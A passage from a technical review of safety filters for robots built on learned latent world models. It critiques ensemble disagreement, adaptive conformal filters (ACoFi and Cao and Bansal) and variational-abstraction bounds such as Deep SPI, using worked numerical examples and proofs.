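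This effect is much larger than in simulation, but the towers always had the same arrangement of blocks. Every replayed sequence was also dangerous, so the replays do not measure how often UNISafe would interrupt harmless play. Seo and colleagues show a person playing by remote control with little interference, but do not report how often UNISafe intervened needlessly.

### Disagreement over long rollouts

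UNISafe assumes that the ensemble disagrees where the world model is wrong. Berger and colleagues list it among the methods that carry this assumption over from models of joint positions and speeds to latent models. Their own ensemble follows UNISafe's design, but they score it with a different divergence.

They trained RSSMs from images on four simulated tasks, with five random seeds per task: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. From each training run, they took the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and generated ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each state. They used a decoder to predict the robot's body position from every latent state, then executed the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted positions were from the true ones.

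When disagreement was low at the start, it stayed low while the distance grew throughout the rollout. When it was high at the start, it quickly fell to the same low level, and the distance also grew. Rollouts from familiar starts stayed accurate when a new image corrected the latent state before every prediction, so the growing distance must come mainly from imagining many steps in a row, not from the decoder.

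Some of the fall in disagreement would have happened anyway, because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts for their extreme disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This effect can't explain why disagreement stayed flat for the familiar starts even as the predictions went wrong. Those starts had the lowest disagreement to begin with, so chance alone would have made it rise.

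Berger and colleagues attribute the pattern to an attractor effect, in which imagined rollouts drift towards latent states that are common in the training data. Suppose most of the hopper's recorded steps come from successful hops. If it is about to fall, the model may predict that it recovers and keeps hopping. Because the ensemble was trained on many such hops, its members agree about each further step, even though the real hopper is lying on the ground. By contrast, when a model that predicted body positions directly was tested on a similar cheetah from an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high.

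Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the drift is only qualitative, and the projections behind it show only the best training run on each task. They suspect that the drift comes from how such models learn their latent space, in which case a better uncertainty estimate would not be enough to fix it, but they did not test this.

Berger and colleagues measured the overestimated rewards over 5,000 imagined rollouts per setting, and the results are consistent with a drift towards successful behaviour. Part of the difference between imagined and real rewards may have a simpler cause. The policy chose its actions for the imagined states, so a real hopper in a slightly different position may fall if it repeats them without using new observations.

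Disagreement may still be useful for a single prediction, since starting points with high disagreement also had larger errors from the outset. But it failed to indicate the error that accumulates over a long rollout.

### Which kind of error UNISafe depends on

UNISafe's first run-time check involves only one prediction. At every real step, the encoder updates the latent state with a new image, and the ensemble scores the next transition from that state. The results of Berger and colleagues give no particular reason to distrust this check.

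The second check relies on the safety value, which the network learned from imagined rollouts of up to 20 steps for the car and 30 for the robot arm. If disagreement rises at any point in a rollout, the margin becomes negative, and the value stays negative even if disagreement later falls. A rollout that starts in an unfamiliar state and then drifts to familiar ones is therefore not a serious problem for UNISafe, because the first step already counts as a failure.

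A rollout from a familiar start is more dangerous because disagreement may never rise. Suppose each prediction leaves a block 0.2 degrees too upright. No single step looks unusual, but after 30 steps the imagined block is 6 degrees too upright, which could keep it standing when the real block would fall. The value network would then learn that the block was safe, and both checks may allow the action that topples it. New images give the filter more chances to intervene as the real block tips, but they may come too late.

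Limiting rollouts to 30 steps keeps the training states closer to real images, but it does not remove this problem. Each update of the value network uses the network's own estimate for the next latent state, so the value of one state combines a long chain of predictions, however short the rollouts are.

An attractor effect would probably make the safety value too optimistic if most of the familiar behaviour were safe, and in the Jenga data seven out of eight runs did not end in a collapse. It is unknown whether the effect made UNISafe's safety value too optimistic, because Berger and colleagues tested neither a safety value nor a task with falling blocks, and their rollouts were longer than UNISafe's.

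### Evidence that model error is predictable

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic. They trained a 350-million-parameter version of Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated tasks and tested it on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. For each sequence they computed three warning signals:

- how much a predicted latent state changes if the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again
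- how much a prediction still moves during the last steps of its computation
- how much predictions vary when they start from different random noise

After being divided by the amount of motion in the scene, all three signals had a rank correlation with rollout quality of about 0.8 in absolute value. Quality was measured by how much better the rollout's images were than repeating the last real frame.

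In this large test, signals that take little compute identified many bad rollouts. But Berger and colleagues asked a somewhat different question. A signal can predict which of 9,000 sequences will go badly and still not rise as a particular rollout goes wrong. Some of the correlation may also reflect differences between easy and hard tasks. When Hansen and Wang tried to pick out tasks on which the rollouts were no better than a repeated frame, the three signals scored 0.92 to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the amount of motion alone scored 0.93. For tasks on which the model ignored the robot's actions, the signals scored 0.87 to 0.89 and motion scored 0.80.

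All three signals come from a single model, so none of them measures ensemble disagreement. That model is a transformer, not an RSSM, so it may not share the attractor effect.

Hansen and Wang make a stronger case that the errors come from gaps in the data. On ten new tasks, the original model's rollouts were 12 decibels worse than a repeated frame. After the model was trained on 50 trajectories per task that a planner collected by seeking high values of the first signal, its rollouts were 3 decibels better than a repeated frame. Training on data from random actions improved image quality almost as much, but a planner using the resulting model earned clearly less reward. These results support UNISafe's premise that unfamiliar situations deserve suspicion, and they agree with the car test in which more data made the uncertainty term unnecessary.

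Evidence on ensembles is more mixed. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that ensemble disagreement ranked errors near the training data but became less reliable further away. Adding a measure of how well the training data supported each prediction made the ranking worse in both held-out tests, while disagreement alone remained informative. UNISafe relies on disagreement mainly away from the training data, but it only needs unfamiliar transitions to score above the threshold and does not have to rank them correctly.

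An ensemble that ranks errors well can still badly underestimate their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a model of a four-legged robot that uses joint measurements instead of images. After 100 steps, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. But only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation of the ensemble's spread, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

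One reason was that the software fed the ensemble's average prediction back to every member at each step, so differences between members could not build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. UNISafe has a similar limitation. All its networks score transitions from the same imagined latent state, so their score cannot directly include the errors that produced that state.

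Other detectors also struggle with errors that look realistic. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a network on real transitions to recognise impossible predictions. It scored 0.80 and 0.69 on two navigation tasks, on the same scale from chance to perfect. They note that no method can correct an error from the prediction alone if the predicted state could really have followed. An imagined block that stays upright when the real one falls could be such an error.

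Seo and colleagues could test this directly in the block simulation they already use. They could take imagined rollouts that stay safe and below the uncertainty threshold, repeat the same actions in the simulator, and count how often a block falls.

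## Adjusting the filter to observed prediction errors

Engineers set UNISafe's uncertainty threshold before the robot starts work, and it stays fixed. But a robot with a camera can check a prediction against the next image, which arrives a fraction of a second later. Two filters from 2026 use this feedback. ACoFi (adaptive conformal filtering) tracks errors in the predicted safety value, while a filter by Cao and Bansal tracks errors in the predicted latent state. Both use adaptive conformal inference to turn past errors into a safety margin.

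### Adaptive conformal inference

Ordinary conformal prediction sets an error bound once, from calibration data, and relies on exchangeability. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a version for data that change over time, and tested it on stock-market volatility. The method keeps a record of past errors and uses one of their quantiles, $q_t$, as the bound for the next error. A fraction $1-\alpha_t$ of the recorded errors lie within $q_t$, and the method adjusts $\alpha_t$ after every step:

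$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\lambda$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise.

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the bound. A step without a miss raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01, so four such steps offset one miss. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring $\alpha_t$ to zero, where the bound becomes infinite and the next error cannot exceed it.

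The guarantee depends on this infinite bound. Since misses stop once $\alpha_t$ reaches zero, $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\lambda$, and by the same reasoning it never rises above $1+\lambda$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps then gives

$$\Big|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\Big| \;\le\; \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\} + \lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

This holds for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not, but it is a weak statement because it concerns only how often the bound fails. A bound that was infinite on four steps out of five and zero on the fifth would also have a 20% miss rate.

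The step size matters a lot for short episodes. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 on daily stock prices. For a robot episode of 100 steps that starts at $\alpha_1 = 0.2$, that step size would make the right-hand side 1.61, which guarantees nothing. A step size of 0.05 reduces it to 0.17, but larger steps can make the bound swing between too narrow and too wide.

### ACoFi

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, start from an ordinary latent safety filter. Its value network estimates $Q(z,a)$, the safety value of taking action $a$ in latent state $z$. One step later, the encoder has produced the next latent state $z'$ from a new image, so the filter can compute an updated estimate from the discounted safety Bellman equation:

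$$R = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma\min\{\ell(z),\, V(z')\}.$$

The error is $\max(Q-R,\, 0)$, so it counts only when the first estimate was too optimistic. Adaptive conformal inference turns past errors into a bound $q$, and the task policy's next action passes only if

$$Q(z,a) > q + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z).$$

If $\gamma$ is close to 1 and $q$ is zero, this is nearly the usual rule with a fixed threshold $\varepsilon$. If the threshold is 0.1 and recent errors have raised $q$ to 0.3, the action needs a value of about 0.4 to pass the filter.

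Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the task policy's actions lead to a learned value below $\varepsilon$ on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of all steps. They call this a "soft safety guarantee". It applies only to the learned value, which may be wrong about where the obstacles are. They also claim only that the fallback policy is the safest one available, not that it is safe.

They also restate the result as a share of the steps on which the task policy acted, but this does not follow. In 1,000 steps, a target miss rate of 0.2 allows about 200 misses. If the fallback policy controls 700 of those steps, all 200 misses could occur in the task policy's 300 steps, a miss rate of two thirds.

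Huriot and colleagues' first experiment uses a simulated car whose controller steers toward a goal and ignores two obstacles. The value network learned from a car with constant speed and exact steering. In the tests, they also varied the speed, the steering or both at random on every step, by up to 100% of the normal value. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, on which the learned value fell below the threshold.

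| Dynamics | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car reached every goal with each method. ACoFi used the fallback policy on 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed threshold, so part of its advantage may come from using the fallback more often. The theorem explains little of the improvement, because it would have allowed misses on about 23% of steps, and even the fixed threshold, which has no such guarantee, missed on fewer than 1% of steps.

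These counts are of steps that the network classified as violations, not of collisions. The same network determined when to intervene, so an obstacle it misclassified would be missing from both the interventions and the counts.

The second experiment, a car task from Safety-Gymnasium with a DreamerV3 agent as the task policy, has the same limitation. Over 1,000 steps, the learned value was negative on 287 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and between 20 and 54 with ACoFi, depending on the target miss rate. But the filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi. In both experiments, Huriot and colleagues defined the margin $\ell$ as the true distance to the nearest obstacle, which a robot with only a camera would have to estimate.

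### A radius around the predicted latent state

ACoFi's error compares two estimates from the same value network. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare the world model's prediction with what the camera shows. At each real step, their filter works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the new image into a latent state. The filter measures the distance $e_t$ between this state and the one the world model had predicted.
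2. Adaptive conformal inference updates the radius $q_t$ from these errors. If $q_t$ is larger than a fixed cap $q_{\max}$, the filter uses the cap, so the radius is $\bar q_t = \min(q_t, q_{\max})$.
3. The world model predicts the next latent state $\hat z'$ under the proposed action, and an optimiser looks for the lowest safety value within the radius:

$$\bar V = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z'\rVert \le \bar q_t} V(z).$$

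4. If $\bar V$ is above a threshold $\delta$, the robot executes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.15. While predictions are accurate, the radius is small, and the lowest value within it might be 0.45, so the action passes. After several large errors, the radius is wider and might include a state with a value of 0.1, so the filter would reject the same action.

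Without the cap, a run of misses can make the radius infinite. Every latent state then falls within it, including the most dangerous, and the filter rejects every action. Cao and Bansal set the cap from held-out runs, in the way UNISafe sets its threshold, so that with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, at most a fraction $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ of a new run's errors exceed the cap. For a simulated robot arm, they used 100 runs, $\alpha_{\text{traj}} = 0.1$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}} = 0.05$, which gave a cap of 2.0.

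The optimiser uses projected gradient descent, which moves step by step towards lower values without leaving the allowed region. It can stop at a local minimum, and the true lowest value is then worse than the one the filter uses. The search raises the computing time to about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters Cao and Bansal tested. This is within the 67 milliseconds available on their real arm.

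### Errors on up to 47% of steps

Let $m$ be the share of an episode's $T$ steps on which the error falls outside the radius. Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$,

$$m \;\le\; \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \alpha + \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

Any error outside the radius must exceed either $q_t$ or the cap. Adaptive conformal inference limits how often errors exceed $q_t$, and the calibration runs limit how often they exceed the cap. The theorem's bound is the sum of these two limits.

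The settings for the simulated arm were $\alpha = 0.2$, $\alpha_{\text{traj}} = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. For an episode of 100 steps that starts at $\alpha_1 = 0.2$, the bound is $0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.47$, so with probability at least 95%, the error falls outside the radius on no more than 47 steps. The bound falls towards 30% as episodes get longer. On the real arm, Cao and Bansal set both $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ to 0.25. The bound for 100 steps is then 62%, and it holds with probability at least 75%.

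The bound is looser than necessary because its last term also covers the harmless case of too few misses. The same proof shows that the excess of misses is at most $(\alpha_1+\lambda)/(\lambda T)$, or 0.05 in the simulated example. Using this limit instead lowers the total from 47% to 35%.

Neither figure puts a limit on safety violations. A robot arm could make 99 accurate predictions and knock over a vase on the one step where its prediction was wrong. An error outside the radius may also concern something harmless, such as a shadow on the table. Even when the true next latent state lies within the radius, the robot is safe only if the learned safety value is right and the fallback policy works. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

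The 95% figure also depends on the assumption that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter can break this assumption, because its recovery actions may be missing from the calibration data. A change in the environment also breaks it. If the floor becomes slippery and every error exceeds the cap, the error can lie outside the radius on every step. The theorem therefore does not cover the sudden changes that the filter is meant to handle, and the evidence that the filter handles them is experimental.

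### A car in a slippery zone

In the clearest experiment, a simulated car has to avoid an obstacle and drives through a slippery zone where its speed rises by a factor of 1.5. The world model's training data contained no such zone. Cao and Bansal compared how three warning signals changed as the car entered the zone.

UNISafe's ensemble disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. The ensemble receives a latent state and an action. The car's position and heading were familiar, so all the networks could predict the same next position, which would have been correct at normal speed. Disagreement scores did not differ noticeably between the slippery zone and the rest of the map.

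ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps because it becomes positive only if the updated safety estimate is lower than the earlier one, and here the updated estimate was at least as high. The value network had learned from rollouts at normal speed, so both estimates were based on the same wrong speed. The threshold did not adapt and the car hit the obstacle. In ACoFi's own tests, the speed changed at random on every step, which may cause sudden drops in the learned value more often than a steady increase in speed does.

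The distance between predicted and encoded latent states rose sharply as soon as the car got ahead of its predicted position. The radius grew, the lowest safety value within it fell, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal chose this example to illustrate their method, so it does not show how often ensembles fail in this way. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) reports a related failure in a driving simulator. The encoder captured information about obstacles, but that information faded during imagined rollouts. Ensemble disagreement scored 0.52 at detecting obstacles, where 0.5 is chance.

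The car example also does not show that the filter's radius is the right size. Suppose a car normally drives at 1 metre per second and its model predicts 20 steps per second. At 1.5 times the speed, each prediction is off by 2.5 centimetres. If the car can turn by at most 1.25 radians per second, its turning radius also grows from 0.8 to 1.2 metres, so it has to start turning 40 centimetres earlier when driving straight at a wall. A filter radius that covered only the 2.5-centimetre displacement would be too small, because the safety value of every state within it still assumes normal speed from then on.

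The filter may have intervened in time because the search found latent states much worse than any the car could have reached in one step. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* warns that latent states close to a prediction can correspond to physically impossible outcomes. This extra pessimism helped here, but elsewhere it could stop a robot needlessly. The theorem does not determine how large it will be.

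### A vase and a tomato

In a more complex simulation, a Franka arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, including 1,286 failures. Cao and Bansal compared their filter with UNISafe, ACoFi and the original latent safety filter, first with the model's ordinary errors and then with two deliberate mismatches. In one, they changed the model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05 seconds. In the other, they delayed the model's images by two or four steps.

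With ordinary errors, their filter failed least often of the four and succeeded about as often as the others. With the mismatches, it succeeded most often and failed far less often than ACoFi or the original filter. UNISafe failed least often under the mismatches, but often left the task unfinished. It repeatedly classified the latent state as unfamiliar and called the fallback policy, and the arm often moved into other unfamiliar states and stalled there.

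Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished under the mismatches. They explain that the task policy had not learned to continue after an interruption, and argue that stalling the arm does less harm than breaking a vase. By that standard, UNISafe was the safest choice in the mismatched simulations, while their filter better balanced safety with finishing the task. All four filters used the same threshold of 0.15 but computed their safety values differently, so tuning each threshold separately might have changed the comparison.

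In the hardware experiment, a Franka arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The world model learned from 350 successful and 150 failed throws. In each of three conditions, Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded action sequences that had failed and 20 that had succeeded with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. They wanted to see how many of the failed throws each filter could rescue and how many of the successful ones it would leave intact.

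- **Familiar throws:** all four filters rescued a substantial number of the failed sequences.
- **A sudden, forceful jerk:** the original filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter prevented many.
- **Images ten steps late, or two-thirds of a second:** Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued many sequences, and the next-best filter rescued half as many.

The delayed images are the best evidence that observed errors contain information missing from ensemble disagreement. An old image looks ordinary, so it should not make the ensemble disagree, but it no longer matches the arm's current actions. In a recorded example, the prediction error stayed high throughout and rose sharply as the dustpan tipped, while UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold.

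With 20 sequences per condition, small differences between filters could be due to chance. The replays also gave UNISafe an advantage, because the actions followed a fixed recording and the arm could not get stuck as it had in the simulation.

### Errors that come too late or leave no trace

A filter of this kind reacts only after a prediction has been wrong. That was soon enough for the car, which was still some distance from the obstacle. But if the first prediction error occurs at the step when the tomato leaves the dustpan, widening the radius on the next step is too late to prevent the failure.

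Small errors that accumulate are also hard to detect. The filter measures the error of one prediction at a time, but the safety value comes from many-step rollouts. If those rollouts drift as they did for Berger and colleagues, the value network can learn from badly wrong predictions while each one-step error looks normal and the radius stays small.

Some errors do not show up as prediction errors. If the encoder omits a hazard, the predicted and encoded states can still match perfectly. Mootz and colleagues construct a system in which they always match while the true state becomes increasingly dangerous. In principle, image delay can also go unnoticed. If an arm moves at constant speed, late images advance by the amount the model predicts, even though the arm is no longer where they show it.

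*Modeling Latent Disturbances* prepares the filter for prediction errors before they occur. It trains the safety value against a second network that shifts the world model's predictions in the most harmful direction. Calibration limits the size of the shifts, and a penalty discourages latent states unlike those in the training data. With this training, the failure rate fell from 11.4% to 3.8% on a simulated car whose steering reversed at random, and from 44% to 13% on a real robot arm. But the allowed shifts depend on the uncertainty that the world model learned from its training data. If that data included no slippery zones, the shifts might not cover a 1.5-fold increase in a car's speed in such a zone, whereas the next camera image would show it.

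## Bounds on the gap between latent model and environment: variational abstraction and Deep SPI

Adaptive filters widen their margins after a wrong prediction, but they do not bound how often the real robot fails. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and their collaborators have tried to prove a bound on the gap between the latent model and the environment. They measure the model's average one-step error on real data and use it to calculate how far a probability or return computed in the model can be from its real value.

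### A model small enough to check

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start from a policy that another reinforcement-learning method has already trained. They run it in the environment and train a variational autoencoder on the recordings. The result has three parts:

- an encoder $\phi$ that turns each real state into a latent state of 9 to 16 bits
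- the probabilities of moving between latent states, with the rewards
- a distilled policy, which imitates the original but chooses its actions from the latent state

Sixteen bits allow 65,536 latent states, few enough for a model checker such as PRISM or Storm to compute the probability that the distilled policy reaches a failure. This avoids the solver errors of the latent safety filters. But the result holds only for the distilled policy, so engineers would have to deploy it instead of the original.

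A few bits of each latent state hold safety labels, which a known function computes from the real state, so the encoder cannot map states with different labels to the same latent state. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, one label records whether the cart's position is below 1.5 and another whether the pole's angle is below 0.15 radians. Such labels are easy to compute from a list of positions and speeds, but computing them from a camera image would require a failure classifier, which makes its own errors.

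The label bits also partly protect against an encoder that maps everything to the same vector, because the model has to predict the next labels as well. Training still tended towards this collapse. With ordinary sampling of the recordings, the cart-pole model ended up using only two of its 512 latent states. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by sampling neglected states more often and changing the weights of the loss terms during training.

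### Local losses and the value-difference bound

Let $\xi$ describe how often the distilled policy visits each real state and takes each action there in the long run. The local reward and transition losses are

$$L_R = \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\xi}\,\big|R(s,a) - \bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|,$$

$$L_P = \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\xi}\; d_{TV}\big(\phi P(\cdot\mid s,a),\; \bar P(\cdot\mid \phi(s),a)\big).$$

Here $\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is the distribution of the next latent state obtained by sampling a transition from the real environment and encoding the outcome. $\bar R$ and $\bar P$ are the model's predictions, and $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance.

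Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem requires the error to be small from every state, but these losses are averages over the states the policy visits. The losses also reflect part of the encoder's error. If the encoder merges two real states that lead to different latent states, one prediction can't fit both, so $L_P$ rises. A hazard that affects neither the labels nor the later latent states, such as the unlabelled cable, does not change the losses.

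Let $Q(s,a)$ be the discounted probability of failure after action $a$ in state $s$, in which a failure $n$ steps later counts as $\gamma^n$, and let $\bar Q$ be the model's value. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\xi}\,\big|Q(s,a) - \bar Q(\phi(s),a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

To see why, let $\Delta$ be the average gap on the left. Errors in the model's prediction of the next latent state contribute at most $\gamma L_P$, because the model's failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The rest is the gap that remains at the real next state. In the long run, next states have the same distribution as current ones, so this part averages at most $\gamma\Delta$. Therefore $\Delta \le \gamma L_P + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the bound. The argument requires an environment where the agent can run forever, which includes tasks that restart after each episode.

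With a discount of 0.99, the loss is multiplied by 99. A transition loss of 0.01 therefore gives a bound of 0.99, which is almost uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A bound of about 0.05 requires a loss of 0.0005. Even then, the bound applies to discounted failures, so a failure that is certain to happen 100 steps ahead counts as only 0.37. A discount closer to 1 would give late failures more weight, but the bound grows without limit as the discount approaches 1.

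The bound is also an average over all the states the policy visits, whereas engineers usually want to know the risk from the start of an episode. In episodes of 200 steps, only one step in 200 is a start, so the gap there can be up to 200 times the average. Keeping the gap at the start within 0.05 would require a loss of about 0.0000025. Likewise, if a rare hazard such as a wet patch accounts for one step in 1,000, the bound for it is 1,000 times weaker than the bound on the average.

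### Estimating the losses from recorded steps

The transition loss contains the real distribution of next states, which nobody knows. Estimating it directly would mean returning to the same state many times. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on the loss that needs only the transitions that actually happened:

$$\hat L_P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[1 - \bar P\big(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \phi(s_t), a_t\big)\Big].$$

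If the model gave a probability of 0.7 to the latent state that followed, the step adds 0.3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimates for the reward loss and for this upper bound are both within $\varepsilon$ of their true averages with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$T \ge \frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The experiments use $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.005$, which requires about 33,400 steps. At a discount of 0.99, the sampling error is also multiplied by 99, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 adds another 0.99 to the bound. Reducing that addition to 0.05 takes 13.4 million steps.

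Even this number is optimistic, because the proof assumes the steps are independent. A robot rolling down an aisle produces dozens of nearly identical transitions, which provide much less information than the same number of independent ones.

In a random environment, the estimate can be far above the true loss. If a worker steps out of a doorway half the time and the model predicts that probability exactly, the true loss is zero but the estimate is 0.5. Shmueli and Shperberg had the same difficulty when they tried to certify their multi-agent model.

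### Losses between 0.2 and 0.6

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks, including the cart-pole and a simulated lunar lander. The inputs were two to eight numbers, such as positions and speeds, not images. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, but for most models the transition loss ended between 0.2 and 0.6.

At a discount of 0.99, these losses give bounds between 20 and 59 on a quantity that can't exceed 1. For a loss of 0.2, the bound falls below 1 only if the discount is below 0.83. At such a discount, a failure ten steps ahead has a weight of less than 0.16. The paper states that the measured losses themselves bound the difference in values. For failure probabilities, this follows from its theorem only when the discount is 0.5 or less.

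The paper also suggests that the true losses are often lower than the estimates. That is possible in a random environment, but if each action has only one possible outcome, the quantity being estimated is the true loss. Four of the five tasks are like this apart from their random starting positions, so the losses there must come mostly from the models.

A likely cause is the division of a continuous world into cells. Suppose a car moves 25 centimetres per step through cells one metre long. It stays in its cell three times out of four and otherwise enters the next one. The latent state does not record where in the cell the car is, so a model that learns these frequencies has a loss of $0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. Smaller cells may not help. With cells of 10 centimetres, the car advances two cells half the time and three cells the other half, and the loss rises to 0.5, because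 total variation does not depend on how far the predicted cell is from the actual one.

The experiments report losses and returns, but no model-checked failure probabilities or counts of real violations. They therefore show that a small discrete model can support a good policy, but they do not test a safety claim.

### Easier training and hidden states

The autoencoder's training minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than $L_P$ itself, and Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that this does not necessarily deliver the theoretical guarantee. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) replaces the variational autoencoder with one based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It reports distilling policies up to ten times faster, generally with a better abstraction, and without the special sampling and changing weights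 that the earlier method needed. Lower losses would tighten the bound, but the method still models the environment as a Markov decision process.

The bound assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, which is a demanding assumption for an agent with a camera. If $s$ were just the image, two identical images could lead to different futures, and the bound's step from one state to the next would no longer hold. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2024) addresses partial observability by learning to update a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. Any guarantee then also depends on how accurate the belief is.

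### A new policy on old data

All these losses are averages over the states that one policy visits. An agent that improves its policy inside the model needs a bound for a policy it has not yet run. In *Deep SPI* (SPI stands for safe policy improvement), Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) study when losses measured under the old policy are still informative about the new one.

Deep SPI describes two ways in which measurements taken under the old policy can mislead. One is poor coverage, since the new policy may go where the old one almost never went. In the paper's example, the model predicts a reward of 20 in such a region, although the true rewards there are negative, and the best policy in the model goes straight there.

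The encoder may also merge situations that differ only under the new policy. Suppose a warehouse robot slows down at every junction. Two junctions then have the same value under its current policy, and the encoder can give them the same latent state without penalty. If turning fast saves time at the first junction but tips the load at the second, a new policy that turns fast at the first must also do so at the second, because both have the same latent state.

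### The importance-ratio condition

*Deep SPI* therefore limits how much the policy may change in one update. The largest importance ratio between the old policy $\pi_b$ and the new policy $\pi$ is

$$D = \sup_{s,a} \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}.$$

The new policy also has to choose among the same actions as the old one, so it cannot take an action that the old policy never took. If $D < 1/\gamma$, the gap between the new policy's return in the environment, $\rho(\pi)$, and its return in the model, $\bar\rho(\pi)$, satisfies

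$$\big|\rho(\pi) - \bar\rho(\pi)\big| \;\le\; N \cdot \frac{L_R/\gamma + K_V L_P}{1/D - \gamma}.$$

Both losses are computed from the old policy's data. $N$ is the old policy's average episode length, which again converts an average over visited states into a statement about the start of an episode. $K_V$ limits how much the model's predicted return can change per unit of latent distance. The transition loss uses the Wasserstein distance, so in a continuous latent space a small error in the predicted position adds only a small loss. In exchange, the theorem requires that the model's dynamics stretch distances between latent states by a factor of less than $1/\gamma$.

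The limit of $1/\gamma$ comes from an argument like the one for the earlier bound. Evaluating the new policy on old data requires reweighting each action by its ratio, which is at most $D$. The gap carried over from the next state is then multiplied by $\gamma D$ instead of $\gamma$. If $\gamma D$ is 1 or more, the gap no longer shrinks from step to step and the proof yields no bound.

With a discount of 0.99, the ratio must stay below about 1.0101. If the old policy chose an action half the time, the new policy may choose it at most 50.5% of the time. The bound also loosens quickly near this limit, because the factor $1/(1/D-\gamma)$ is 100 for an unchanged policy, 199 for a ratio of 1.005, and 10,100 for 1.01.

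### What "safe" improvement guarantees

Applying the bound to both policies gives the improvement theorem, which holds if the encoder stays fixed during the update:

$$\rho(\pi) - \rho(\pi_b) \;\ge\; \bar\rho(\pi) - \bar\rho(\pi_b) - \zeta,$$

$$\zeta = N\Big(\frac{L_R}{\gamma} + K_V L_P\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

If the model predicts that the new policy will raise the return by 15 and $\zeta$ is 10, the real return rises by at least 5. "Safe" here means that the return does not get worse, and the theorem does not cover safety costs or failures. If a robot's reward depends only on the number of parcels it delivers, a new policy that delivers more parcels but hits more shelves still counts as a safe improvement.

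The proof of the gap bound holds whatever the reward represents, so one could also apply the bound to a predicted cost. This would limit how much each update can increase the expected cost, but it would not make an unsafe starting policy safe, and small permitted increases could add up over many updates.

The error term $\zeta$ is large for ordinary settings. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount of 0.99, episodes of 200 steps, a ratio of 1.005 and a discrete latent space, the constants in the paper give $K_V = 200$. If reward predictions are perfect and the transition loss is 0.001, $\zeta$ is about 12,000, although the discounted returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200. Reducing $\zeta$ to 10 would require a transition loss below one in a million.

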